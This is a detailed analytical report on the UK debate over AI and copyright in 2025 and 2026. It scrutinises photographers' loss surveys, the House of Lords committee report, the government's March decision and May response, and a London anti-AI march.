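Photographers can lose work to AI and still earn more overall if their other work grows faster. Average turnover rose from about £105,000 in the 2025 survey to £117,000 in the 2026 survey. If the average loss applies to the 58 per cent who lost work, adding those losses back gives an average turnover without AI of about £113,000 in the first year and £137,000 in the second. Demand would therefore have had to rise by 21 per cent in a year. That is possible, but a change in who answered the survey seems at least as likely to explain the figures.

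The AOP survey's finding that the number of commissioned images members licensed had fallen by 65 per cent has a similar problem. The photography blog PhotoWorkout gives the underlying figures in *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026). The total fell from about 1.8 million images to 628,000, or 65 per cent, while the number licensed per person fell from 10,500 to 4,800, or 54 per cent. PhotoWorkout took the totals to cover the whole membership, but 3,000 people licensing 4,800 images each would make 14.4 million. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that they cover about 170 people in 2025 and 130 in 2026. If so, part of the 65 per cent fall happened because fewer people answered the question.

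### From 600 replies to £1.88 billion

At the parliamentary meeting on 8 June, Doran used the £34,900 average to estimate the loss across the AOP and then across the country. Whether the AOP estimate is valid depends on whose losses the average describes, and published accounts differ. PoliticsHome's *UK’s Creative Industries Say Transparency Is Needed To Protect Jobs From AI* called the 2025 figure an average "per member", while Doran wrote "per professional photographer" in her own article.

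PetaPixel gave the total loss in 2026 as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", two amounts that differ by a factor of about a thousand. Whichever is right, £34,900 looks like an average among photographers who had lost work, not among everyone who replied. If the pound figure is right, the total is £34,900 multiplied by 29,000 people, or 58 per cent of the 50,000 professional photographers that Doran counts in the country. If the dollar figure is right, the total is about £1 million and the average comes from 29 people.

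Doran multiplied the average loss by all 3,000 members. The AOP had done the same with the 2025 average to reach a total loss of £43.2 million. The total depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have lost the average amount.

| Who is assumed to have lost £34,900 | People | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the respondents who reported losing work | 348 | £12 million |
| 58% of AOP members | 1,740 | £61 million |
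| Every AOP member (Doran's figure) | 3,000 | £105 million |
| 58% of Britain's photographers | 29,000 | £1.01 billion |
| Every photographer in Britain (Doran's figure) | 50,000 | £1.745 billion |

The survey suggests that £61 million is a better estimate of losses among members of the Association of Photographers (AOP) than the £104 million Doran quoted, but it is probably still too high. It assumes that members who didn't answer the survey lost as much as those who did. It also counts members who could not have lost a commission of their own, because the AOP's 3,000 members include students, agents, affiliated businesses and photography courses.

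The national figure is much weaker. Doran described AOP members as "all high-end professional photographers", and their average turnover is three times the £38,000 she gave as the median for photographers generally. A loss of £34,900 is 92 per cent of that median. If £38,000 is what a typical photographer turned over before AI, they would have about £3,000 left. If it is what they turn over now, AI has already cut their turnover by nearly half. It is hard to believe that the typical British photographer has lost this much and only one association's survey shows it.

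London Freelance Branch records that Doran then raised her estimate of the loss to £1.88 billion after taking the £38,000 median into account. But 50,000 photographers with a turnover of £38,000 each would turn over £1.9 billion in total. The £1.88 billion is therefore close to the profession's whole turnover and can't also be the amount it has lost. *Brave New World?* valued the British photography industry at £2.4 billion and warned that AI could "hollow out" the industry within five years. If the £1.88 billion loss were right, most of that hollowing out would already have happened.

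A fairer way to scale up the survey is to use the share of turnover lost. If 58 per cent of AOP members lost an average of £34,900, the loss across all members is about 17 per cent of their turnover. The same share of £1.9 billion is roughly £330 million. This is still a guess, because AOP members work mostly in advertising, design and editorial, where a client may accept an invented picture. Wedding photographers are probably safer, and product photographers for online shops may be at more risk. Doran did warn her audience that some of the 50,000 were employees and would not all be in the same position, and said she was offering her figure for "perspective".

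She also described the losses as a "value transfer" from photographers to generative AI. Some of the money goes to AI companies, but a client who replaces a £35,000 shoot with a few prompts presumably keeps most of the saving. Photographers would not recover that money if AI companies had to pay to train on their work.

### Incomes that were already falling

Creative incomes were falling long before image generators reached the public in 2022. CREATe, a copyright research centre, surveyed British visual artists in 2010 and again more recently, and found that median earnings had dropped by almost half after inflation, to the £12,500 that Gould also quoted. Illustrators, photographers and fine artists all earned less. Most of the years between the surveys came before generative AI, but it isn't possible to tell from two surveys how much of the fall came after 2022.

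The timing is clearer for authors, whose earnings were falling before generative AI could have affected them. The University of Glasgow's *Future of UK’s writing profession is under threat* reported on a study presented in the House of Commons in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The study found that authors' earnings had generally declined over two decades and that the decline had recently accelerated. It surveyed authors after Brexit and the pandemic, while the cost of living was rising. Publishers were also paying fewer advances, and almost half of authors had never received one. Ganley told peers that authors' incomes had fallen by 60 per cent over 16 years. That is a reason to help authors, but most of the fall can't be attributed to AI.

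Journalism has a similar history. Laura Davison of the NUJ told the June meeting that the number of reporters had "fallen relentlessly" over four or five decades as technology changed.

AI can add to a decline in creative work that began before it. A magazine with a shrinking budget might once have cut an illustration and printed the article without one, but now it can generate a picture. The illustrator loses the commission either way, though only the second case looks like AI's doing. Another magazine might have kept its illustration budget if AI had not offered a cheaper option. Asking people in a survey whether they have "lost work to AI" can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need to compare spending on work that AI can do with spending on similar work that it can't, before and after the systems arrived.

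### Why national statistics miss it

Official figures for the creative industries have been rising, which one might not expect if AI were destroying a large share of creative work. The UK Government's impact assessment of March 2026 put the sector's output at £146 billion in 2024, up 60 per cent since 2010, compared with 24 per cent growth for the economy as a whole.

Those figures are almost useless for this purpose, because £62 billion of the £146 billion came from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes a significant part of the AI industry. An AI company that put illustrators out of business could therefore appear in the statistics as growth in the creative industries. The same overlap affects campaigners' figures. *Brave New World?* compared 2.4 million creative jobs with 86,000 in AI, as though they were separate groups. The growth was also measured from 2010, so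 generative AI was in wide use for only about the last two years of the period.

Like the government's copyright report, the impact assessment accepted that AI can compete with creators. It said AI could "capture a growing share of value traditionally earned by creators and right holders", but can also make creators more productive. It did not estimate the costs or benefits of changing copyright law in money terms, because the evidence was changing too fast. The government promised more analysis of AI's effect on the labour market and commissioned research into how creative businesses license their work to AI companies and use AI themselves.

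The assessment did find that AI was spreading quickly among potential clients, with 25 per cent of British firms having adopted some form of it in January 2026, up from 16 per cent a year before. This fits the photographers' reports of rising losses, although the figure would also include firms that use AI only for tasks such as bookkeeping.

Evidence from job adverts is more encouraging for creative workers. Creative PEC, a research centre for the creative industries, reports in its *AI copyright and the creative industries inquiry submission* (2026) that British employers have increasingly asked for creativity and AI skills in the same advert since generative AI tools were released to the public. The centre takes this as a sign that the two complement each other. In the United States, adverts for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart, and Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing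 Creative Work* (2026) concluded that AI was redistributing work, not replacing it. However, six months is a short time, and Adobe has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI tools to creative professionals.

The larger problem with job adverts is that they don't cover freelance work. If an advertising agency hires a designer with AI skills and stops commissioning freelance photographers, the count rises by one advert and the photographers' lost work isn't recorded. About 70 per cent of the British music workforce is freelance or self-employed, according to UK Music, and most AOP members are freelance. These workers could lose a lot of work without any change in the number of vacancies.

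Doran told peers in November 2025 that the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government on which jobs are short of workers, had included photographers on its temporary shortage list. She found this hard to reconcile with the closure of several university photography courses and some photographers' agencies, and she blamed generative AI for the agency closures. The listing is also hard to reconcile with a profession that has lost most of its turnover, though it does not prove that photographers are in demand across the board.

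### Creative workers who gain

Most creative workers now use AI, including many who dislike it. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026) reports a survey of British creatives in which 94 per cent used AI in some part of their process and 42 per cent relied on it daily. Yet 70 per cent feared it would replace creative roles, and only 11 per cent thought AI-generated work creatively valid. Translators have some of the clearest losses, but they were also the heaviest users of AI in the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, with 37 per cent using it, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*.

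People who use AI don't necessarily gain from it. A translator, for example, may have to use it because clients now pay too little for a translation from scratch. But TechRadar's *A wake up call* reported a worldwide survey of more than 1,000 photographers in which 81 per cent of those who had adopted AI in their work said their work-life balance had improved. They spent fewer hours on repetitive editing, and 64 per cent said clients "didn't notice any difference". The survey came from Aftershoot, which sells AI editing software, so it deserves at least as much suspicion as the AOP's survey. It also concerned editing photographs, not generating them. The same photographer could save an evening's editing each week and still lose two commissions a year to an image generator.

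Novelists were also more divided over AI than the campaign's slogans suggest. In Collett's survey, 85 per cent expected AI to reduce their future income, but 80 per cent of respondents saw some benefit in it for society. The novelists and publishing professionals she surveyed thought romance writers were most at risk, followed by thriller and crime writers. Sixty-six per cent called romance writers "extremely threatened".

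The effect of AI and the wider market on commercial illustrators seems to depend on how established they are. One illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* said, "we are the busiest we've ever been right now". Another, who had worked for Adobe and Universal, was thinking of leaving after 16 years. Kyle Webster, an illustrator who used to work for Adobe, had been to six conferences in a year and found that most of the freelance artists he met who had no agent were struggling. These are anecdotes, but they point to struggling freelancers whom membership surveys and job adverts both tend to miss. *Brave New World?* raised a related worry, that AI would remove the junior and mid-level jobs in which artists learn the trade. Reports of lost income would not include people who never get a first commission.

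## January to March 2026: the campaign before the government's report, and what the government decided

The five creators' organisations published *Brave New World?* at the end of January, about seven weeks before the 18 March deadline for ministers to publish their report and impact assessment. Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, had reminded MPs of the deadline earlier that month, according to Westminster Brief's *Creative Industries*.

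By then ministers had largely stopped defending the opt-out. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had told a committee of MPs in September 2025 that the government no longer had a preferred option. *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, records that she and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, later told peers the same. Kendall called this a "reset moment". But neither minister ruled out an exception, and both implied that they would not announce a final position in March. Campaigners therefore wanted ministers to promise not to introduce a new exception in another form.

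### The authors' empty book

The biggest public action of these weeks took place at the London Book Fair, which opened on 10 March. Ed Newton-Rex, who had organised the silent album a year earlier, launched the paperback *Don't Steal This Book*. Its pages were blank except for the names of nearly 10,000 authors, and campaigners gave copies away at the fair, according to Lovelace's *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book*. The names included Kazuo Ishiguro, Philippa Gregory and Alan Moore, according to downthetubes' *Don’t Steal This Book*.

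The back cover of *Don't Steal This Book* read "The UK government must not legalise book theft to benefit AI companies" (Mouriquand, 2026, for Euronews). Newton-Rex had already made much the same demand about music in the track titles of the earlier album. The government's position had shifted since then, but the demand was still relevant because ministers had not ruled anything out.

The 10,000 authors lent their names to a project that Newton-Rex ran, although Publishers Weekly's *LBF 2026* (2026) described them as the organisers. Their support is good evidence of how widely authors shared the demand, but adding a name takes much less commitment than giving up a day's work to protest.

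Publishers supported the book too. In *Don't Steal This Book*, the MP Valerie Vaz (2026) recounted visiting the fair on its first day and finding the Publishers Association promoting the book on its stand. Oxford University Press also backed the campaign, according to its *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026). Authors and publishers could easily agree on the campaign's demand because it did not specify how they would divide any licence fees.

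Another argument at the fair was about jobs. Keith Riegert, who runs the American publisher Ulysses Press, told a panel that "anyone who isn't AI literate is probably unemployable". Publishers Weekly called this the fair's most divisive moment. Riegert later said that the harm AI might do to people terrified him and that he had wanted people to prepare. The authors' demand would not have helped anyone worried by his remark, because publishers could still have preferred staff who use AI even if ministers had ruled out every exception.

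In the week before the fair, Newton-Rex had published a paper about another exception that ministers were considering as a compromise, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The paper got much less attention than the book but was probably more relevant to the decision ministers still had to make. Few people by then expected them to revive the original opt-out, but a narrower exception was still possible.

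### Whom the Lords committee heard

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the results of its inquiry on 6 March, twelve days before the government's deadline. It had questioned 21 witnesses in seven sessions and received 29 written submissions.

The creators' side included the Association of Photographers, the Society of Authors, UK Music and the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS). Peers questioned Google, the Startup Coalition and two larger technology trade bodies, and received written evidence from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They also heard from copyright academics, engineers and the two secretaries of state. AI companies were therefore better represented than in the government's consultation, where the creative industries supplied most of the responses.

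The committee described two possible futures for Britain. In one, AI companies get permission to use British work, pay for it and can then sell their models without legal doubt. In the other, the country gradually comes to accept unlicensed use and depends on foreign models whose training material outsiders cannot inspect. The committee thought only the first was compatible with Britain's long-term interests.

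It then took a position on three different changes to the law:

- It asked ministers to say publicly that they would not introduce a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out.
- It asked them to rule out any other copyright reform that would remove the incentive to license works for training.
- It opposed widening the existing research exception to cover all research and development before a product reaches the market.

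CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, had suggested the wider research exception. Under it, companies could have experimented freely, and their duties to disclose and license would have started when they brought a product to market. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, objected that companies would then train without consent at the stage when rightsholders had the most bargaining power. Peers agreed with the publishers, but did not propose removing the existing exception for non-commercial research.

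### How good the committee's reasons were

Peers argued that technology companies would not ask for a new exception if they thought British law already clearly allowed commercial training. They concluded that the companies were trying to weaken copyright, and that calling the request a clarification was misleading. The first point is sound, but the conclusion goes a little too far, because a company may believe it is acting lawfully and still want Parliament to remove the risk of a long court case. However, a broad exception would settle every doubt in the developers' favour, so calling it a clarification would understate the change.

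The economic evidence mattered more. Meta cited an estimate by the consultancy Europe Economics and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, that Britain would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. If that were right, copyright would be costing Britain at least half of its potential AI investment.

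The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was unconvinced, with good reason. The analysis measured only investment, not any loss to the creative industries. The research centre Creative PEC knew of little evidence that copyright was the main reason AI companies based themselves elsewhere. In a government study of the AI sector, firms mentioned finance and talent as obstacles more often than unclear regulation. Copyright could still be a lesser obstacle worth removing, and the technology trade body techUK told peers that it mattered about as much as energy prices and access to capital. But nobody had shown that an exception would come close to doubling investment.

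The committee scrutinised the creators' figures less closely. It repeated the claim that 86 per cent of authors had lost earnings. It also wrote that musicians face income cuts of 40 to 50 per cent, although *Brave New World?* had presented losses of that size as individual musicians' accounts. The committee then compared the creative industries' £124 billion contribution to the economy with the AI sector's £12 billion. The larger figure includes a great deal of software, and the size of the two industries is a poor guide to how a change in the law would affect either.

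The main recommendation holds despite these weaknesses. If the benefit of an exception is speculative and it would likely do some harm to licensing, Parliament has reason to leave the law alone, even if the surveys exaggerate how much work creators have already lost.

Peers also thought that the government's indecision was doing harm. Reema Selhi of DACS told them that when her organisation offered licences to companies that make image generators, many said they would wait for the outcome of the consultation. A firm decision against an exception would have removed that excuse, but it might not have produced many buyers, because some companies had ignored licensing long before the consultation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Newton-Rex told the committee that rightsholders were keen to license and that the main problem was AI companies' unwillingness to do so. He traced this unwillingness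 back to OpenAI's first GPT model, which was trained on some 7,000 books from a self-publishing website.

### What the committee wanted instead

The committee wanted the law to require large developers to disclose what data they trained on. A regulator would set the format and enforce it. The disclosures would be more detailed than the summaries the European Union requires, and smaller British firms would have lighter duties. Developers had objected that full lists would reveal trade secrets, so peers suggested that companies could give the most sensitive details to the regulator in confidence. In that case, an illustrator might never see whether her work was on a list, and would have to rely on the regulator to act for her.

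The disclosure duty would in principle apply to every model available in Britain, wherever the company trained it. This would avoid part of the problem in Getty's case, because Parliament can set conditions on products sold in Britain. The illustrator would learn about copying done abroad, but the duty would not make that copying unlawful. The committee also accepted that a heavy duty might lead companies to delay or withhold new models in Britain.

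Peers concluded that the tools for reserving rights were too fragmented and put too much work on individuals. They favoured combining three methods of keeping an owner's terms attached to a work as it moves around the web. A picture can carry a digitally signed note about its origin and a hidden watermark, and a fingerprint computed from the image can identify it after someone has stripped out the note. An opt-out would need similar technology, but under the committee's scheme a developer that found no note would still need permission.

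The committee also wanted standards for labelling wholly AI-generated content, with legislation if voluntary labels proved inadequate. Google's AI summaries posed a more specific problem for news publishers, because they can answer readers' questions without sending them to the article. Peers wanted publishers to be able to stop Google from using their articles for training or summaries and still appear in search results.

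The committee's boldest recommendation was new protection against unauthorised digital replicas, with safeguards for free expression. The Independent Society of Musicians had described an AI project that copied the vocal style of the Welsh rock band Holding Absence and gained millions of streams on Spotify, some from listeners who thought they were hearing the band. British law has no personality right, so a singer whose voice is imitated must rely on a patchwork of other claims, including passing off, which mostly helps people who are already famous.

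Google agreed that unauthorised replicas were among the most pressing problems. The second half of the recommendation, protecting creators against AI outputs "in the style of" their work, was much less likely to win agreement. Such a rule could help the photographer whose tiger pictures an image generator can imitate. But Andres Guadamuz, a copyright academic at Sussex, warned the committee that protecting style through copyright would come close to giving artists monopolies over techniques. The committee did not say how a court would distinguish one photographer's style from the way many people photograph tigers.

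Peers also considered creators who no longer own their copyright. Film directors and actors often have to assign their rights to a producer, who would then collect any AI licence fee. Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society asked for a right to payment that a creator could not give up in a contract. AI developers would pay, and a collecting society would pass the money on. The committee asked ministers only to explore this idea, but such a right would do more for many freelances than an opt-in rule that leaves the decision and the fee to their clients.

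Finally, the committee wanted the government to support British AI models with open training data. It pointed to Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, as evidence that developers can build competitive models this way. Ministers would have to promise payment for copyright works used in any such model, unless an existing exception covered the use. As a funder, the government could do this without waiting for a new copyright law, but helping a British model compete would take a lot of money.

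Rightsholders' organisations welcomed the Lords committee's findings. The Music Publishers Association (MPA) said that many of the recommendations matched its own policies, including the rejection of a copyright exception. Stephanie Reeves of the British Copyright Council agreed that ministers "must decisively rule out any copyright exception", in the council's *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*.

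### The decision of 18 March

Kendall announced the decision in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). She said that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, that "we have listened", and that the government no longer had a preferred option. In the accompanying report, the UK Government said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would meet its objectives for the economy and the public, but it did not say when that would be.

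Ministers gave several reasons for waiting. They had little evidence about how copyright affects AI development in Britain, and couldn't tell how much investment a reform would bring. American courts were still deciding whether training was fair use, and the European Union was reviewing its disclosure rules. The licensing market was growing, but companies published too little about their deals for anyone to judge the effects.

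The government did not rule out a copyright exception. The law firm Osborne Clarke advised its clients that "all options remain on the table". Some respondents to the consultation had suggested narrower exceptions, for example for commercial science and research or for AI tools that detect harm. Wilkins noted that the government discussed these and said any exception would cover only lawfully obtained material. It might also come with a payment to rightsholders set by law. Campaigners feared that a company could train a general-purpose model for research and sell it afterwards, which would make the boundary of a research exception difficult to draw.

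On the other subjects the 2025 Act required it to cover, the government mostly chose to watch and encourage. It would work with industry on best practice for disclosure, which might inform later legislation. It would also support technical tools that the market had developed, look further into the obstacles to enforcement and stay out of the licensing market for now.

Kendall also announced four strands of work. The table compares them with what the Lords committee had requested less than two weeks before.

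| Strand | The government's promise | Date given | The committee's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | A consultation on the harm done by copying someone's likeness without permission | Summer 2026 | New legal protection, extending to style |
| Labelling | A taskforce on best practice for labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | Common standards, and legislation if necessary |
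| Creators' control of their works | A review of the available tools and of best practice in disclosure | None | A legal duty of disclosure on large developers |
| Independent creators | A working group on whether government should help them license their work | None | Ways of getting payment to individuals, perhaps through a right they cannot sign away |

Some of this work later fell behind schedule. Even if finished on time, the work would not have changed anyone's rights, because its outputs were a consultation, a taskforce report, a review and a working group.

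Digital replicas looked like the issue most likely to lead to a law. Ministers accepted that existing protections left gaps and said they would consider a personality right. Some people in both industries also supported better protection, whereas no proposal about training had support in both. But Kendall's statement referred only to a person's likeness and did not mention imitation of an artist's style, so it offered nothing to illustrators whose clients can now generate passable versions of their work.

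The strand on independent creators addressed, in principle, the division between large rightsholders and individuals. Kendall said it should not be that "only the big and powerful can assert their rights", but the working group's first task was to decide whether the government had any role.

### The Creative Content Exchange

Kendall also repeated a promise from the government's 2025 plan for the creative industries to set up a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where owners of digitised cultural material could sell or license access to it, including for AI training. The first participants were public institutions, including Historic England, the Science Museum Group and The National Archives. They would test different ways of charging. Wilkins reported that a working pilot platform was due by summer 2026.

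Such a marketplace could help a small AI company that wants 200,000 captioned photographs of machinery and would find it hard to negotiate with every owner. It could also help a museum that has no staff who know how to price such a collection. Meta told the Lords committee that the exchange could support voluntary collective licensing of material that reflects British culture. The Independent Society of Musicians thought it might be useful if it worked with existing collecting societies and if creators could check how companies had used their work.

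Newton-Rex called the exchange "a solution in search of a problem and a total waste of time". He pointed out that licensing deals were already happening without it, and worried that ministers might later allow unlicensed training and cite the exchange as proof that they supported licensing. The March report contained no sign of such a plan. He was right, however, that a marketplace gives developers little reason to pay for anything they can already collect from the web for free.

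The pilot was also a poor test of what individuals could earn, because museums and archives hold large, well-catalogued collections, some of which AI companies can't get elsewhere. The illustrator has perhaps a few hundred pictures, most of them visible online. The committee welcomed the exchange as a pilot but asked ministers not to rely on it. It wanted any marketplace to suit individual rightsholders and small AI firms as well as large ones.

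### Copyright in works with no human author

The government came closest to a firm legal change on computer-generated works, which had hardly featured in the protests. Since 1988, British law has given copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. The person who made the arrangements for the work legally counts as its author. The government proposed to remove this protection because copyright is meant to encourage human creativity and there was no evidence that the rule was still useful. Most respondents to the consultation question agreed.

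A publisher might generate a picture of a fox with a short AI prompt and put it unchanged on a book cover. If a court found that the picture had no human author, a rival could copy it under the proposed law without infringing copyright. Clients who want exclusive rights would have slightly more reason to commission an illustrator.

The proposal would probably have little effect. Many clients wouldn't mind if someone copied a picture from last month's newsletter. Those who did could pay a designer to rework it, since the government intended to keep protection for works that people make with AI's help. Courts would have to decide how much human work is enough. The proposal also needed legislation, so the 1988 rule stayed in force after the announcement.

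### What each side got

The news industry's trade press treated the government's 18 March report as a retreat, as in Press Gazette's *UK government backs down on plan to water down copyright*. Some lawyers were critical. Simmons & Simmons titled its commentary *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). In *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, Fairhurst (2026) wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" while it waited for events elsewhere.

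Both descriptions are accurate, because ministers had abandoned the plan that started the campaign but hadn't met the British Copyright Council's demand to rule out any exception. Authors had asked ministers not to "legalise book theft", and the decision met that request only for the time being.

AI companies didn't get what they wanted either. Google had told the Lords committee that Britain would struggle to attract AI investment without a commercial exception, and the government offered none. Kendall's statement did list other help for the industry: £500 million for a unit to build British AI businesses, £1 billion for public supercomputers and a promise to buy up to £100 million of new computing hardware from British firms.

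The delay mattered most to British start-ups that adapt already-trained models in the UK, because they still faced the legal risk that a copyright exception would have removed. Big developers could keep training abroad while ministers gathered evidence.

### The reply to the Lords on 15 May

*Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (UK Government, 2026) appeared on 15 May and mostly repeated the March positions. The government had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). The committee had asked for a final decision within twelve months, but ministers again refused to commit until they were confident about the results.

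Ministers came nearer to the committee's position on one point. Peers had wanted a public statement that AI companies operating in Britain should obtain licences for training. Ministers instead wrote that developers must get permission to use copyright works "unless they can show an existing copyright exception applies", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *UK government responses to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Rightsholders can usefully quote this in negotiations because it puts the burden of justifying unlicensed copying on the developer, whereas in 2024 ministers had stressed how uncertain the law was. However, the statement only describes existing law and does not address copying abroad.

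Slaughter and May also noted that the government had not ruled out a broader exception. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, was pleased that ministers no longer favoured the opt-out but wanted them also to reject a new commercial research exception. She said that "best practice alone will not promote licensing", and that only a mandatory framework would treat developers equally, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Her point about fairness is a good one, because under a voluntary code a company that discloses its sources risks lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids.

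Keeley also suggested using the new fund for British AI companies to insist on disclosure and respect for copyright. The government's reply disappointed some people, but *Government Response to Lords’ Inquiry on AI and Copyright* (2026), from the university research centre DECaDE, welcomed the reply's support for licensing, transparency and technical standards.

### How far campaigning caused the change

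Kendall said the change was a response to the creative industries' opposition. The *Financial Times* had reported before 18 March that ministers would delay the reforms after a backlash from those industries, according to *Lords warn UK risks sacrificing creative sector for uncertain AI gains* (2026). The timing supports her account, although ministers have an incentive to say they listened, because it sounds better than admitting that a policy didn't work.

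In December 2024, ministers preferred the opt-out even though they knew most of the practical objections to it. By September 2025, they no longer preferred it. Between those dates, people had responded to the consultation, musicians and newspapers had protested, and the Lords had repeatedly defeated the government. Any exception would have needed legislation, and peers had shown that they could make it difficult to pass.

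The same dates suggest that the protests of early 2026 deserve little credit. Nandy had disowned the preference six months before campaigners handed out the empty book, and the press had reported a delay before the fair opened. The book may have made it harder for ministers to bring back an exception in March, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Campaigners also had an unusually weak proposal to attack. Some AI companies and researchers disliked the opt-out because it would have been stricter than the rules in competing countries, and Complete Music Update doubted that it was much use to AI companies at all. If the technology industry had united behind it, the government might have resisted the campaign for longer. The Lords committee also recorded that a secretary of state had acknowledged that nobody had a workable opt-out to offer.

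The campaign made the opt-out politically difficult, but it did not persuade the government to adopt the campaigners' own proposal of licensing in all cases, backed by compulsory disclosure. The American lawsuits and the lack of economic evidence explain better than the campaign does why ministers did not replace the opt-out.

By 19 March 2026, the law had not changed for the illustrator since the consultation opened. She gained no new claim, but she kept her existing one against companies that copied her fox in Britain for commercial training, which the opt-out could have taken away.

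## February to June 2026: artists join a wider protest movement against AI

While the creative industries waited for the government's copyright report, some artists began protesting alongside people with different worries about AI. On Saturday 28 February 2026, picture-book illustrators and at least one musician marched through King's Cross in London with climate activists, technology workers and people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the marchers wanted the government to regulate AI companies, but the march's official demands did not include paying artists.

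### Past the AI companies' offices

The march set off from OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and stopped for speeches outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. It ended at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury. Pull the Plug's sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, advertised free food and a discussion there.

Pull the Plug and PauseAI led the organising. Pull the Plug was only a few months old and campaigned mainly against harm that AI already does. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to stop companies from building more powerful systems. A text that Salleh (2026) circulated in *for concern of biocultural regionalists* lists three smaller groups as joining them: Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies; Blaksox; and Mad Youth Organise, which wants to tax large technology firms to pay for mental health programmes. The text lists no union or creators'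 body.

Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reported that Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of its British customers, gave a speech about the power of digital platforms. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at York, said that the electricity requested for planned data centres exceeded the whole country's peak use in February. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, had worked in the AI industry for 12 years and now wanted to persuade others to leave it. Another PauseAI organiser spoke about autonomous weapons.

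Artists were more prominent in the crowd than among the speakers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that many of the protesters interviewed were worried about the creative industries. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come together. One had spent six hours making her flag, which read "AI is the thief of everything". She said AI was "just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Her friend worried that people might one day have no need to make pictures at all, a concern that licence fees would not address.

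A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme in which AI companies would need authorisation for each legitimate use of the technology, whereas record labels and publishers want the companies to need permission for each work they copy. A song generator trained entirely on paid-for music would satisfy the labels, but under Andy's scheme the authorities might still forbid it if they thought it frivolous.

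Another creative worker, a volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wrote about the day in the UK branch's *March Against the Machines* (2026). She relied on technology for her job and said that many marchers wanted tools that "expand human creativity" and weren't rejecting AI. One placard that day read "Stop using AI", but most creative workers now use AI themselves, and a movement that made this demand would exclude them.

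### How many people came

Most estimates put the march at a few hundred people. Transformer reported 300 at the peak, and PauseAI (2026) said "more than 300". MIT Technology Review's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) put the turnout at "a couple hundred". In the *Spectator*'s *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) counted about 100 at the opening rally, when some people had presumably not arrived.

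Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including the discussion in the church. That total is possible, but the discussion can't have added many people. One marcher described about a dozen tables there, with six people at the marcher's own, which suggests about 70 people in all, and most of them had probably marched. For the total to reach 500, roughly 200 people would have had to come and go during the afternoon.

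The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of marching with "thousands of other people", which is almost certainly wrong. No other account supports that figure, and the text that Salleh circulated, which carried Extinction Rebellion UK's name, gave "nearly 300".

A crowd of 300 was large for this cause, though small for London. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the group's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people. A protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 attracted a few dozen. PauseAI later drew about 1,000 people to a rally in November 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

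The artists' own campaign was much bigger by any measure except marching. It had supplied most of the responses to the government's consultation, and thousands of authors would soon lend their names to the empty book. Artists therefore did not need the new groups for numbers. Pull the Plug and PauseAI could offer them people willing to spend a Saturday in the street and an audience that had never thought about copyright. (One man who worked in finance told MIT Technology Review that he had come along with his roommate because he didn't have much else to do.)

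### Pull the Plug and binding citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug began at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. The group raised artists' complaints among others. Its homepage in December, *Let People Control AI*, referred to "the theft of copyright". In February, the group wrote on its website that AI "copies real art and real articles" without the creators' permission and without paying them.

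But Pull the Plug wanted the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. It did not ask for licences or disclosure. On its *About Us* page, the group describes itself as neither against technology nor "anti-AI", and says it will set up its own assembly if ministers refuse.

The group took the idea of a citizens' assembly from the climate movement, where Extinction Rebellion has long demanded one. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Citizens' Assemblies*, an independent organisation chooses people at random from across the country, as courts choose a jury. The members spend several weekends learning about and discussing the subject, then make recommendations to the government.

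Pull the Plug wants the recommendations to be binding, which would be difficult to achieve. If an assembly decided that AI companies must license every work they train on, ministers would still need a new law, and MPs and peers could amend or reject the bill. A government could promise in advance to introduce whatever the assembly recommended, but couldn't guarantee that Parliament would pass it. In practice, "binding" would mean a political commitment that ministers would find embarrassing to break. Transformer noted that similar demands in other movements have rarely made much progress.

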